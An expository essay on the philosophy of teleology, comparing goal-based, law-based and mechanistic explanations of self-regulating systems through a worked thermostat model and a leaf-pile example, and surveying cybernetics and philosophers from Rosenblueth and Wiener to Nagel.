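# Goal-based and mechanistic explanations of systems that return to a target state

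## A thermostat, a leaf pile and three kinds of explanation

Many systems return to the same condition after something disturbs them. A heated room warms up again after someone opens a window, and a human body stays close to 37°C in winter and summer. Philosophers and scientists explain such returns in three main ways. A goal-based, or teleological, explanation (from the Greek *telos*, "end" or "goal") explains an event by the end it leads to, as in "the heater came on to keep the room warm". A regularity-based explanation shows that the same event follows from general laws and the conditions at the time. A mechanistic explanation shows how the system's parts, their activities and their arrangement produce the event.

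Philosophers disagree about how these explanations are related. Some think that talk of goals is a convenient shorthand for laws or mechanisms. Others think that it captures something real that laws and mechanisms leave out. A more general question is whether one fact can have two complete explanations. Jaegwon Kim held that it cannot if the explanations are independent of each other. A thermostat and a pile of leaves are enough to illustrate these difficulties.

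### The room and its heater

A room has a heater that is either on or off, and a thermostat set to 68°F. The thermostat switches the heater on when the room falls below 66°F and off when it rises above 70°F. Between those two temperatures, the heater stays as it was. Engineers call this gap hysteresis. *Modelica by Example*, an introduction to a modelling language, points out that without it the heater would switch constantly in response to tiny changes in temperature. The two degrees on either side here are wider than the 0.5 to 1°F that *Relay Control*, a set of course notes on on/off controllers, gives as typical for home heating.

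Let T be the room temperature, T_out the temperature outdoors, and u the state of the heater, 1 for on and 0 for off. The temperature then changes at the rate

dT/dt = −k(T − T_out) + h·u

The first term is the heat lost through the walls, which grows with the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. The second is the heat the heater adds. Suppose k is 0.5 per hour, h is 25°F per hour and it is 40°F outside. These numbers are invented, but the equation is standard. PathSim's *Thermostat*, a tutorial for a simulation package, has the same pair of equations with two thresholds, and the simulated temperature oscillates between the thresholds.

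With the heater off, the room drifts towards 40°F. With the heater on, it drifts towards T_out + h/k, which is 90°F, the temperature at which the walls lose heat as fast as the heater supplies it. In both cases, the gap between the room's temperature and the one it is drifting towards shrinks by the same proportion every hour, so the time the gap takes to shrink from one size to another is (1/k) times the natural logarithm of their ratio. When the room cools from 70°F to 66°F, its gap to 40°F shrinks from 30 degrees to 26, which takes 2 ln(30/26) hours, or about 17 minutes. Warming back to 70°F shrinks the gap to 90°F from 24 degrees to 20 and takes about 22 minutes, so the heater runs for 22 minutes out of every 39. If someone airs the room until it cools to 50°F, the heater needs 2 ln 2 hours, or about 83 minutes, to return it to 70°F.

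A system's target state is the state, or small set of states, to which it returns. For the room, this is the band from 66°F to 70°F. The term does not imply that anything wants the room to be there. Airing the room is a perturbation, a disturbance that moves a system away from its target state or off its path there. The basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system ends up in the target state. In this simple model, it includes every starting temperature. With the heater off, a room that starts at 90°F cools to 70°F in about an hour, then begins the same cycle as a room that started at 50°F.

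The room stays in the band through negative feedback, in which a measured departure from a set value causes a change that reduces the departure. *Top-Down Causation by Information Control* (2007) describes how a comparator finds the difference between the system's state and the goal, then sends an error signal that activates a controller to correct the error. An on/off thermostat uses the same loop, but its error signal can only turn the heater on or off.

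A target state does not require feedback of this kind. With the heater disconnected, the room still has a target state of 40°F. If someone warms it with a camp stove and then takes the stove away, it cools to 40°F again, although nothing measures its temperature or holds a setting. The usual example of such a return is a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, which later posed a problem for attempts to define goals by behaviour. The heated room is different because it would not come to rest anywhere in its band. If the heater stayed on or stayed off, the temperature would leave the band and move toward 90°F or 40°F, respectively.

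### Where regulation fails

The thermostat works only within a range of conditions. When it is 20°F outside, the heater can warm the room towards 70°F but never above it, so the heater never switches off. When it is below 16°F outside, the heater cannot keep the room even at 66°F.

| Outdoor temperature | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|
| Below 16°F | Heater always on, room settles below the band |
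| 16°F to 20°F | Heater always on, room settles inside the band |
| Between 20°F and 66°F | Heater switches on and off, room cycles between 66°F and 70°F |
| 66°F to 70°F | Heater always off, room settles inside the band |
| Above 70°F | Heater always off, room settles above the band |

The middle row is an instance of a general condition. In *Model Predictive Control of Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, Sanfelice and Altin (2026) use the same equation, with time measured so that k equals 1, to design a controller that steers a room into a temperature range. They assume that the outdoor temperature is below the range and that the outdoor temperature plus the heater's capacity is above it. Here the capacity is h/k, or 50 degrees, which gives the outdoor limits of 20°F and 66°F. The result also depends on how fast the room loses heat. An open window that doubles k to 1 per hour halves the capacity,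 and on a 40°F day the room then settles at 65°F with the heater running constantly.

Because of these limits, a thermostat's setting determines the room's final temperature only while the heater has capacity to spare. *Quantum physics and biology* (2023) makes the common claim that the initial data are irrelevant to the outcome because the temperature chosen on the thermostat determines it. On a 40°F day, the room's starting temperature is indeed irrelevant. But on a 10°F day the room settles at 60°F, and turning the dial from 68°F up to 72°F makes no difference.

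*Dynamic and Thermodynamic Models of Adaptation* (2021) presents the physiologist Walter Cannon's account of how organisms keep their internal conditions steady as a restoring force that pulls the body back towards a comfort zone. If the deviation is too large, the body cannot return to normal functioning, so its basin of attraction is limited. The room in the equation, however, can recover from any starting temperature so long as the weather allows it.

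*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that allows for dependence on the starting state. An observer first picks a "good set" of states, which in the paper's example is a room between 19°C and 25°C. The controller is a good regulator if the good set contains at least one non-empty collection of states that the system never leaves once inside. When it is 40°F outdoors, the whole band qualifies, whether the heater starts on or off. On a 10°F day nothing qualifies, because the room cools out of the band from every point in it. The definition covers staying in the target state but not the recovery from 50°F, which the basin of attraction describes.

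### Leaves in a corner

In an invented example, a pile of dead leaves lies in the corner of a yard. A child kicks the pile apart in the evening, and by the next afternoon it is back. In one version, wind blowing past a wall forms an eddy, a patch of circling air, which gathers the leaves. In the other, there is no eddy, and a gardener rakes the leaves into the corner.

Leaves can pile up in an eddy without any special arrangement. A physics forum thread started by Josh0768, *Why does wind blow leaves in circles?*, includes an informal but adequate explanation. Air that enters an eddy behind an obstacle or at the corner of a building may spiral upwards to escape, and leaves stay behind because they settle faster than the air rises. Nothing steers a leaf elsewhere in the yard towards the corner. It blows about until it happens to enter the eddy, and then it stays. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics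 at Different Levels* (2014) draws much the same distinction in abstract terms, between a system that computes its distance from a goal state and acts to reduce it, and a system that changes at random until it reaches the state and then remains there.

Someone who looked at the yard only once a day could not tell the two versions apart, because both piles have the same target state and recover from the same kick. But if someone takes down the wall, the eddy pile stops forming, while the gardener keeps raking. And if someone asks the gardener to use the other corner, the gardener's pile moves even though the wall and the wind haven't changed.

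### Three explanations for each case

Suppose the heater came on at 7:17 this morning. The goal-based explanation is that it came on to keep the room near 68°F. The regularity-based explanation starts from the conditions at 7:00, when the room was at 70°F with the heater off and it was 40°F outside. By the law of cooling, the room reached 66°F about 17 minutes later, and a thermostat of this type switches on just below that temperature. The mechanistic explanation describes the parts inside the thermostat. A strip of two metals that expand at different rates bends as the air cools, and at a certain point the bend closes an electrical contact and lets current through to the heater.

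For the eddy pile, the regularity-based explanation is that loose, light objects collect in the slow air behind a wall when the wind blows across it, and that the wind blew across this wall last night. The mechanistic explanation is that air flowing round the edge of the wall carried the leaves into the eddy, where they fell faster than the air could lift them out. A goal-based explanation would be something like "the leaves gathered there in order to be out of the wind". Nothing in the yard makes this true, and it doesn't help predict what would happen if the wall came down.

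The natural explanation for the gardener's behaviour is goal-based: she raked the leaves into the corner to keep the lawn clear. A regularity-based explanation might cite her habit of raking on the day after a windy night and the fact that last night was windy, though this habit is a much looser generalisation than the law of cooling. A mechanistic explanation would describe the rake, her arms and the processes in her nervous system that moved them. Nobody could give the neural part in full, but most people would expect it to exist.

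So a goal-based explanation looks right for the gardener and wrong for the eddy, while the thermostat is disputed. In *Teleology*, a short book on ends and functions in nature, Tugby (2024) writes that the thermostats in his home are arguably goal-directed systems, and suggests the same of the water cycle. Someone who accepts this for the thermostat but is unsure about the water cycle needs to explain what the thermostat has that rain and rivers lack.

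### Which fact needs explaining

Part of the disagreement disappears once we specify which fact we are explaining. Philosophers call this fact the explanandum, and a system that returns to a target state has at least three.

One fact to explain is a single event, such as the thermostat switching at 7:17. Another is the room's general tendency to return to about 68°F. A calculation that starts from 70°F at 7:00 explains the switching, but it doesn't cover a room that starts at 50°F or 90°F. To explain the tendency, we have to show that the room reaches the band from all of these starting temperatures. We can show this with the equation when the outdoor temperature is between 20°F and 66°F. The third fact is that a system with this tendency exists at all. An explanation of that has to include the people who designed, bought and installed the thermostat, because details about cooling don't explain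 why it is on the wall.

Goal-based explanations are least controversial when they explain why such systems exist, at least where people made them. The thermostat is there because someone wanted a warm room. *Goal-directedness*, Heylighen and Joslyn's entry in the online cybernetics reference Principia Cybernetica Web, extends this explanation to organisms. Natural selection takes the place of the designer, since lineages that did not maintain themselves have died out. The eddy has no such history; someone presumably built the wall, but not to gather leaves.

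So two people can appear to disagree when they don't. If one says the heater came on because a strip of metal bent, and the other says the thermostat is there to keep the family warm, they are explaining different facts and both can be right. The hard cases are those where a goal and a mechanism are both supposed to explain the same fact, such as the switching at 7:17.

### The worry about future causes

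Goal-based explanation is much older than the other two in their modern forms. Aristotle recognised four kinds of answer to a why-question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality*. One can explain a statue by its bronze (the material cause), its shape (the formal cause) or its sculptor (the efficient cause). The fourth kind is the final cause, the end for which something happens. Lombrozo and Carey (2006) quote his example of a man who walks about "to be healthy", and note that he also applied the idea to stones, which he thought fall in order to reach their natural place. The usual account is that Descartes and other early modern thinkers drove final causes out of science, though Tugby cites recent scholarship arguing that historians have exaggerated the break. People still suspected that explaining something by its goal meant letting the future act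 on the past. If the heater comes on at 7:17 and the room reaches 70°F at 7:39, nothing that happens at 7:39 can have flipped the switch 22 minutes earlier. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, quoted in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, thought that people reject teleology because they equate it with the belief that "future events are active agents in their own realization".

Tugby argues that the suspicion rests on a misreading. A knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, and a cut that never happens cannot have caused anything. The same reasoning applies to the thermostat. On a 10°F day the heater comes on just below 66°F, but the room keeps cooling towards 60°F. The room does not return to 70°F, so a later return cannot have caused the contact to close. Yet it is as natural as on any other day to say that the heater came on in order to warm the room. Whatever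 makes that explanation true must already be in place when the heater comes on.

It is harder to say what the goal is. For the gardener it is presumably her wish for a clear lawn, which she has before she picks up the rake. For the thermostat there are several candidates. *Top-Down Causation by Information Control* treats the goal as built into the controller, which would make it a physical feature of the device, like the position of the dial. Virgo and colleagues argue that the good set is imposed by an observer and is not a physical property of the system. The observer might be the engineer who wrote the specification, and a different observer could impose a different set. If they are right, measuring every part of the thermostat would not reveal its goal. If the goal is built in, it should be possible to say which arrangement of parts, or which pattern of behaviour, amounts to having one.

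## 1943 to 1953: purpose defined by feedback and flexible behaviour

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow equated teleological behaviour with behaviour controlled by negative feedback. The seven-page essay is the best-known early attempt to say which arrangement of parts amounts to having a goal, and it became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast from tracking data where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it.

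### Sorting behaviour

Rosenblueth and his co-authors treated an object as something that receives inputs and produces outputs, and left out whatever is inside it. They defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. This definition covers almost everything, so they narrowed it step by step. Each row of the table divides the left-hand class from the row above.

| Division | What decides it | Their examples |
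|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Whether the object itself supplies the energy of its output | A thrown object and a soaring bird are passive |
| Purposeful or purposeless | Whether one may interpret the behaviour as directed to a final condition | A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful, a roulette wheel is not |
| Feedback or non-feedback | Whether signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is going on | A machine that steers towards a moving light uses feedback, a frog striking at a fly does not |
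| Predictive or non-predictive | Whether the object extrapolates the goal's path | A cat heads for where the mouse will be, an amoeba merely follows a source |
| First or higher order of prediction | How many paths the object must foresee | The cat foresees one path, someone who throws a stone at a moving target foresees two |

A goal, in their sense, is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A clock is designed for a purpose but has no goal, because its hands don't move towards any particular final condition. They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, and defended the idea of purpose by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who lifts a glass of water chooses to bring it to her mouth without choosing which muscles to contract or in what order.

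"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) reserves "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that depends on the error, the difference between the object's present state and the final state. A frog's strike at a fly is purposeful but not teleological in this sense. The frog needs to see the fly before it strikes, but the strike is probably over before a signal from the eye could correct it.

The distinction between active and passive behaviour gives an odd result for heaters with thermostats. A heater that burns oil from its own tank is active. An electric heater takes all its energy from the mains, so by their wording it is passive and cannot count as purposeful. They can hardly have intended this. If we count both heaters as active, a heater with a thermostat is purposeful, uses feedback and does not predict.

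The essay also used feedback to explain why some purposeful behaviour fails. If a machine steering towards a moving light overshoots badly, the error turns it back more strongly, so it overshoots further on the other side, and the swings grow until it misses the light altogether. Rosenblueth and his co-authors saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain beneath the main hemispheres. Such a patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when he carries a glass to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. Knowing that he wants a drink is not enough to predict these swings. The essay suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

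### An answer to the worry about future causes

Rosenblueth and colleagues, like Nagel after them, thought teleology had fallen into disrepute because it was associated with causes that come after their effects. A feedback loop involves no such cause. The error that switches the heater on at 7:17 already exists at that time, whether or not the room later warms up. Rosenblueth and colleagues concluded that a teleological system can be as deterministic as any other.

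They also claimed that purposefulness, as they defined it, is "quite independent of causality". This is harder to accept, because an error that controls a machine affects what the machine does. Their definition relies on present causes, so it answers the old worry about future causes better than they claimed. But it also raises the question of what the word "purpose" adds once someone has described those present causes.

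### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised the essay in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), after Wiener's book *Cybernetics* had drawn wide attention to its ideas. He pointed out that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, then a still object "behaves" whenever the things around it move, as the wall in the yard would when leaves blow past it. He also noticed that the essay never defines "correlation", so he gave the word its ordinary meaning of some mutual relationship between two things. On that reading, almost anything could be a goal, because a leaf in the middle of the lawn stands in a definite spatial relationship to the wall just as a leaf in the corner does.

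The narrower definition, in terms of error, excludes both leaves because no error signal guides either of them. But an error is a distance from some final state, and the notion of a goal was supposed to determine which one. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, the root of the dispute was Taylor's claim that purpose is superfluous because ordinary efficient causes explain the same cases adequately. This seems right for the switching at 7:17, which the bending of the metal strip explains. It is less obvious for the room's general tendency to return to its target temperature. The heater comes on at different times and for different periods depending on the weather, and a list of single causes would leave out the feedback that these cases have in common. But feedback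 is itself an arrangement of efficient causes, so Taylor could accept it and still object to calling it purpose.

Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complained that their critic objected to almost everything in the original essay. Their reply includes an example that *The Things We Do*, a book about behaviour and feedback control, quotes at length. A car follows a man in order to run him down. It may have a human driver or mechanical sensors and controls. Rosenblueth and Wiener saw no important difference between the two cases when analysing the car's behaviour. They thought that if we call the chase purposeful when a person is driving, we should also call it purposeful when a machine is.

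In a rejoinder the same year, Taylor conceded that he should have given his own account of purpose, and supplied one. He held that behaviour is purposeful only if the agent desires something and believes the behaviour will help bring it about. The belief need not be conscious. We can say that a man whose chair collapses believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about the chair. On this account, the human driver has a purpose, and the mechanical car has one only if something in it deserves to be called a desire and something else a belief.

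The two sides disagree about whether purpose lies in a pattern of behaviour or in what produces it. The car example doesn't settle this, because it only describes a single chase. If the driver recognises the man as his brother, he may brake, while the mechanical car drives on. Rosenblueth and Wiener could answer that this is also a difference in behaviour, which longer observation would reveal. Taylor would need a case in which the purpose is clear but no amount of behaviour identifies it. One's own purposes are the obvious candidates, because people usually know what they are trying to do without watching themselves.

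Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that a goal must originate in an agent whose goal it is. He describes the 1943 theory as an "artifact model", which tries to understand organisms by comparing them with devices, even though a device gets its purpose from its maker or user. On this view, a torpedo's goal belongs to the navy. Rosenblueth and his co-authors called the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" because it steers by its own error after launch, whoever built it. The two claims are compatible if the navy's plans are used to explain why the torpedo is in the water and the torpedo's error is used to explain why it turned left.

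### Goals that do not exist

According to Lee and McShea's *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (2020), Israel Scheffler posed the problem of the missing goal-object in 1959. People have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone. If these objects don't exist, they can't send signals that correct the search. A definition of purpose that requires signals from the goal therefore excludes these searches, even though they are purposeful.

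The goal can be an ordinary object. If the gardener rakes through the leaves for a ring that is in her coat pocket, she gets feedback from the leaves and the rake but none from the ring.

One possible reply is that feedback does not require signals from an object. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a setting of 68°F, and it works even if nothing is at that temperature. In the same way, the gardener can compare what she finds with her idea of the ring and keep raking because the two don't match. This reply probably preserves the link between purpose and feedback, but it puts the goal inside the agent, close to where Taylor wanted it. Rosenblueth and his co-authors had set out to study objects without looking inside them. Lee and McShea class the 1943 theory as mechanistic because it defines goal-directed behaviour by an internal arrangement.

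### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) defined purpose without referring to error signals or desires. He started from the way an organism's responses suit its circumstances. He argued that this differs from a lucky match because the response and the circumstances both depend on an earlier variable, which he called the coenetic variable, from the Greek for "common".

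The definition has four ingredients, at three successive times:

- C, the coenetic variable, at the earliest time
- E, the relevant state of the environment, at a later time
- R, the system's response, at the same time as E
- G, the goal condition, at a later time still

C affects both E and R, so we can write E = e(C) and R = r(C). Let F(E, R) be the condition that the environment and the response must jointly satisfy for G to come about. The response shows directive correlation with the environment, with respect to G, if there is a range of values of C such that

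F(e(C), r(C)) is satisfied for every C in the range,

while a response that belongs to one value of C fails in the environment that belongs to another. This last requirement excludes cases in which G would come about whatever the system did.

For the thermostat, let C be the outdoor temperature in the morning, and suppose it stays the same all day. E is the rate at which a room at 68°F loses heat, which the room's equation gives as 0.5 × (68 − C) degrees per hour. R is the share of the time the heater runs. G is that the room's average afternoon temperature lies between 66°F and 70°F. The heater adds 25 degrees per hour while it is on, so it adds 25R on average. Condition F is that 25R and E differ by no more than 1 degree per hour, which keeps the average temperature in that range.

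| Outdoor temperature (C) | Heat loss at 68°F (E) | Share of time heater runs (R) | Average room temperature | Average if the heater ran as on the 40°F day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30°F | 19°F per hour | 76% | 68°F | 58°F |
| 40°F | 14°F per hour | 56% | 68°F | 68°F |
| 60°F | 4°F per hour | 16% | 68°F | 88°F |

The last column shows that the response has to suit the weather. A heater on a timer that ran 56% of the time would keep the room warm on a 40°F day, but its response would not change with the weather, so there would be no directive correlation.

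The range of C here is 20°F to 66°F, because the heater's running time varies with the weather only between those limits. Within them, the outdoor temperature affects the heater through the room's temperature, but the definition of directive correlation does not require this. A device that read an outdoor thermometer and calculated the right running time, without ever measuring the room, would also show directive correlation. Rosenblueth and his co-authors would not call that device teleological, because it would have no negative feedback.

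This account doesn't require future causes, since C comes before everything else and G is only what E and R lead to. But it still has trouble with missing goals. If a gardener rakes the leaves to find a ring that is actually in her pocket, raking won't turn up the ring under any range of circumstances. We could say that she would find it if it were in the pile, but we can't say even that about a search for the philosopher's stone, because the stone doesn't exist.

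Conant and Ashby later used Sommerhoff's variables to define regulation in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They proved that, under broad conditions, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, which roughly means that its states correspond to the system's states.

### Braithwaite's plasticity

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite gave a less demanding account of purpose in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). He considered a system in a given starting state and a possible end, and used the term "variancy" for the collection of all sets of outside conditions under which the system would reach that end. The behaviour is plastic if the variancy has more than one member, and a larger variancy means that the system can reach the end in a wider range of circumstances.

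Sommerhoff later gave the example, reported in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, of a rat that learns its way through a maze to a box of food. If someone then floods the maze and puts the rat at the entrance, it swims to the box. It ends up in the same place, though hardly any of its movements are the same as before.

We can measure the thermostat's plasticity in degrees. Suppose the room starts at 50°F and the goal is for it to settle between 66°F and 70°F. With the thermostat working, the room does this at any outdoor temperature between 16°F and 70°F, a range of 54 degrees. With the heater disconnected, it does so only when the outdoor temperature is between 66°F and 70°F, a range of 4 degrees. The 54-degree range is wider than the range for directive correlation because it includes days when the heater runs constantly or never runs. It also differs from the basin of attraction,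 which we find by holding the outside conditions fixed and varying the starting state.

Braithwaite asked how we know the variancy. We might deduce it from causal laws, as with the thermostat, in which case the goal-based explanation adds nothing to those laws. But we might also infer it from past cases. Someone who has seen many rats reach food by different routes can predict that this one will get there through a partly blocked maze, without being able to calculate any of its movements from its nervous system. Braithwaite thought goal-based explanations were worth having in cases like this. Their value then depends on what we happen to know, and it would shrink as we learned more about the rat's nervous system.

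Ernest Nagel soon combined plasticity with persistence, the tendency to resume a course after a perturbation, and biologists have since measured both.

### The definitions applied to the two leaf piles

The gardener has a goal by all of these definitions. She looks for leaves that are still on the lawn and rakes them towards the corner, which is negative feedback. The child's kick determines both where the leaves lie and where the gardener rakes, so there is directive correlation. She can also get the leaves into the corner after any of many different kicks.

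The eddy pile is harder to classify. If the leaves are the object, their behaviour is passive under the 1943 scheme, because all the energy comes from the wind. We could instead treat the wind, the wall and the leaves as one object, which would be active. But that object would still have no feedback, because the wind doesn't blow differently when leaves are missing from the corner.

Whether there is directive correlation here depends on which variables we choose. If R is the flow of air behind the wall, there is none, because the kick doesn't change that flow either. But if E is a leaf's position and R is the push that the air gives it there, both depend on the kick, and inside the eddy they jointly bring the leaf to the corner. To exclude this case, we have to require that E and R could vary independently, which they can't in a steady wind, because a leaf's position fixes the push on it.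 A marble in a bowl raises the same difficulty, and Nagel tried to deal with it.

Plasticity alone does not exclude the eddy. The leaf pile forms again after a hard or gentle kick, with few or many leaves, and in a range of winds. The gardener can cope with more changes, such as the loss of the wall, but the difference is only one of degree.

The definitions also differ in how well they explain the pile's return. If we know that the gardener rakes wherever she sees leaves, we know roughly how the pile recovers and can predict that it won't if she has to work in the dark. Directive correlation explains less, because it shows that her raking matches the position of the leaves and that both depend on the kick, but not how the kick affects her. Plasticity only describes the conditions under which the pile comes back, though that is enough for many predictions.

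We can't tell from any of the definitions which of several results is the goal. Suppose there is a drain in the corner, and the leaves block it every time. Her raking then produces both a tidy lawn and a blocked drain over the same range of kicks, so under directive correlation and plasticity, either result is an equally good candidate for her goal. We could ask her what she wants, but that would go beyond observing her raking. Or we could move the drain to the other side of the yard and see where she puts the leaves.

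## 1953 to 1992: goals translated into laws, and the marble in the bowl

Braithwaite thought that once we can deduce a system's behaviour from causal laws, a goal adds nothing to the explanation. Ernest Nagel made the stronger claim that a statement about a goal has the same content as some statement about laws and conditions, and that the two differ only in what they draw attention to. He argued for this in a 1953 essay and in *The Structure of Science* (1961), then revised his account in two lectures in 1977. He preferred deductive explanation to the other three kinds of scientific explanation discussed in the 1961 book, according to the National Academy of Sciences memoir of him (2024). The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave deductive explanation its standard form.

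### Deriving the switch at 7:17

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) argued in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* that we explain an event by deducing a description of it from general laws and from conditions that held before or during the event. Philosophers call this the covering-law model. In one of their examples, the mercury in a thermometer placed in hot water drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass does.

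The regularity-based explanation of the heater's switching at 7:17 fits this pattern once we state its premises in full. The conditions are:

- At 7:00 the room was at 70°F and the heater was off.
- From then on it was 40°F outside, and the room exchanged heat only through its walls, with k at 0.5 per hour.
- The thermostat was working, and its lower threshold was 66°F.

The laws are:

- A room without a source of heat cools at the rate k(T − T_out).
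- A working thermostat of this type turns the heater on when the room falls below the lower threshold.

From the law of cooling, the temperature t hours after 7:00 is

T = 40 + 30e^(−0.5t)

This equals 66°F when t is 0.286 hours, or about 17 minutes, so the heater came on at 7:17.

Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for such an argument. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must include at least one law that the deduction needs, be testable by observation or experiment, and be true. If it was really 30°F outside, the heater would have come on at about 7:13, and the explanation was never correct, however good the evidence for it seemed.

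The generalisation about thermostats is hardly a law of nature. But under the model we can also explain a generalisation by deducing it from wider laws, as physicists deduce Galileo's law of falling bodies from Newton's laws and the mass and radius of the earth. We could deduce the one about thermostats from the way the two metals expand and a description of the strip and its contact. The mechanism then supplies a further set of conditions for the explanation. The room's general tendency to return to the band also counts as explained, because it follows from the equation.

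We have to include the condition that the heater was off at 7:00, since between the two thresholds its state depends on earlier temperatures. Some critics thought that human behaviour could not be explained by general laws because it depends on a person's history. Hempel and Oppenheim replied that the magnetism of iron also depends on its history, and physicists have found laws for it.

Someone who made the same deduction at 7:00 would have predicted the switching. Hempel and Oppenheim held that an explanation is fully adequate only if it could have served as a prediction, so they counted many everyday explanations as incomplete. A burst tyre may explain why a car overturned, but nobody could have predicted the accident from the tyre alone. Later philosophers questioned whether a deduction from laws is always enough to explain an event.

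### What Hempel and Oppenheim left to goals

They had no objection to explaining actions by motives. The gardener rakes because she wants a clear lawn and believes that raking will produce one. They counted both the desire and the belief among the conditions that explain her action, along with everything else that affects what she does. The explanation would also need a general law about what people with such desires and beliefs do. They were willing to call this explanation teleological, provided nobody took the word to mean that it wasn't causal.

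They were stricter about traits that serve an end the organism doesn't pursue. Suppose a butterfly's colouring hides it from birds. We can't infer that the butterfly has this colouring just because the colouring would hide it. Likewise, we can't infer that the heater came on just because that would keep the room warm.

Hempel and Oppenheim conceded that thinking about purposes had led biologists to important discoveries, which the biologists could then state without mentioning purposes. Allen and Bekoff, in *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior*, use this point to divide philosophers of biology into those who think goal-based explanations are essential for understanding organisms and those who think they are only a useful way to organise information.

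### Nagel's translation

Nagel thought that goal-based explanations were legitimate but not a special kind of reasoning. The inference about the butterfly fails because it lacks premises, and he supplied them for similar cases, such as the presence of chlorophyll in plants. Plants that get water, carbon dioxide and sunlight carry out photosynthesis, which they can't do without chlorophyll, so they must contain it.

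In the heater example, the premises are that the room was at 66°F at 7:17 and back at 70°F by 7:39, and that on a 40°F day a room like this one warms up only if its heater runs. It follows that the heater came on. We can say that the heater came on to keep the room near 68°F, which emphasizes the result, or that the room stayed near 68°F only because the heater came on, which emphasizes a condition for that result. Nagel thought the two statements assert the same thing, just as "B is an effect of A" and "A is a cause of B" do.

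The inference is valid, provided that nothing else heated the room. It gives us a reason to believe that the heater came on, but it doesn't explain what turned it on. A warm room at 7:39 is evidence of what happened at 7:17, just as a wet street is evidence of rain. Nagel later allowed for this difference. Patrick Suppes reports in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited* (1980) that Nagel held in 1977 that an explanation such as "fish have gills in order to obtain oxygen" is not causal, whereas an explanation of a goal-directed process is.

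If goal language only shifts attention, we should be able to use it in physics too, and Nagel accepted this. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, notes that one of Nagel's arguments against treating goals as peculiar to biology drew on classical mechanics. We can state mechanics in terms of goals, using principles on which a moving body takes the path that minimises a certain quantity. Yet hardly anyone thinks that a cannonball is trying to minimise anything. Nagel therefore had to explain why goal language is natural for a heater or a kidney, and he tried to do so by describing how such systems are organised.

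### Directively organised systems

Let G be the condition that a system maintains. Larry Wright, in *The Case Against Teleological Reductionism*, sets out Nagel's analysis and applies it to a house with a furnace. We choose a small number of state variables, quantities which together determine whether the system has G or is bound to have it later. A combination of values that guarantees this is a G-state. Over a given period, the system is directively organised with respect to G if:

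- it starts the period in a G-state
- whenever one variable changes in a way that would take the system out of its G-state if nothing else changed, this makes the other variables change so that the system remains in a G-state.

The disturbances must lie within some range, since no system can compensate for all of them. The variables must also be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one can occur at the same moment as any value of the others. Nagel counted every relevant part of the surroundings as part of the system, so an analysis of a cat chasing a mouse would include the mouse.

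His main example in 1977, taken from Cannon's work, was the water content of mammalian blood, which is about 90%. In the simplified version in Mark Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), the kidneys remove water from the blood, the muscles release water into it, and both adjust their rates when the water content departs from 90%.

For example, suppose an animal has 5,000 grams of blood, of which 4,500 are water. Let d be the rate at which drinking adds water to the blood, minus the rate at which sweating removes it. Let m be the rate at which the muscles release water into the blood, and k the rate at which the kidneys remove it. This k is unrelated to the k used for the room. The amount of water in the blood changes at the rate d + m − k, so if the blood starts at 90% water, it stays there as long as k equals d + m. The figures in the table are invented and are in grams per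 minute.

| Situation | d | Change in blood water if m and k stay at 1 and 3 | m after adjustment | k after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| After a long drink | 8 | +6 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Sweating | −4 | −6 | 5 | 1 |

Without the adjustments, the blood would rise to 91% water after about 93 minutes of absorbing the drink, or fall to 89% after about 76 minutes of sweating. With the adjustments, k equals d + m in every row. In a real animal, the concentration has to drift slightly before the organs respond, so it hovers near 90%.

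The variables are independent because no law of nature prevents the kidneys from removing 3 grams a minute while 8 grams arrive, and something like this happens in an animal with failing kidneys. The balance depends on how a healthy animal works.

Nagel considered two other accounts of goals in 1977. One took human intentions as the model, which didn't suit protozoa or plants. The other, associated with the biologist Ernst Mayr, treated a process as goal-directed if a program such as the one in DNA controls it. Nagel objected that people identify goal-directed behaviour without inspecting any program. He also thought a program controls the knee-jerk reflex, even though the reflex has no goal because it isn't persistent. He preferred what he called the system-property view, which requires plasticity, persistence and independent variables.

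### Failed goals and random switching

Nagel's definition applies only while the system's state guarantees that G will come about. A heated room that starts in the band is directively organised with respect to staying there on a 40°F day but not on a 10°F day, even though the heater still comes on to warm the room. Wright presses the objection, which he takes from Scheffler, that behaviour can have a goal it won't reach. A dog paws at a door to get out even if the door will never open, and a cat crouches at an empty mouse-hole to catch a mouse.

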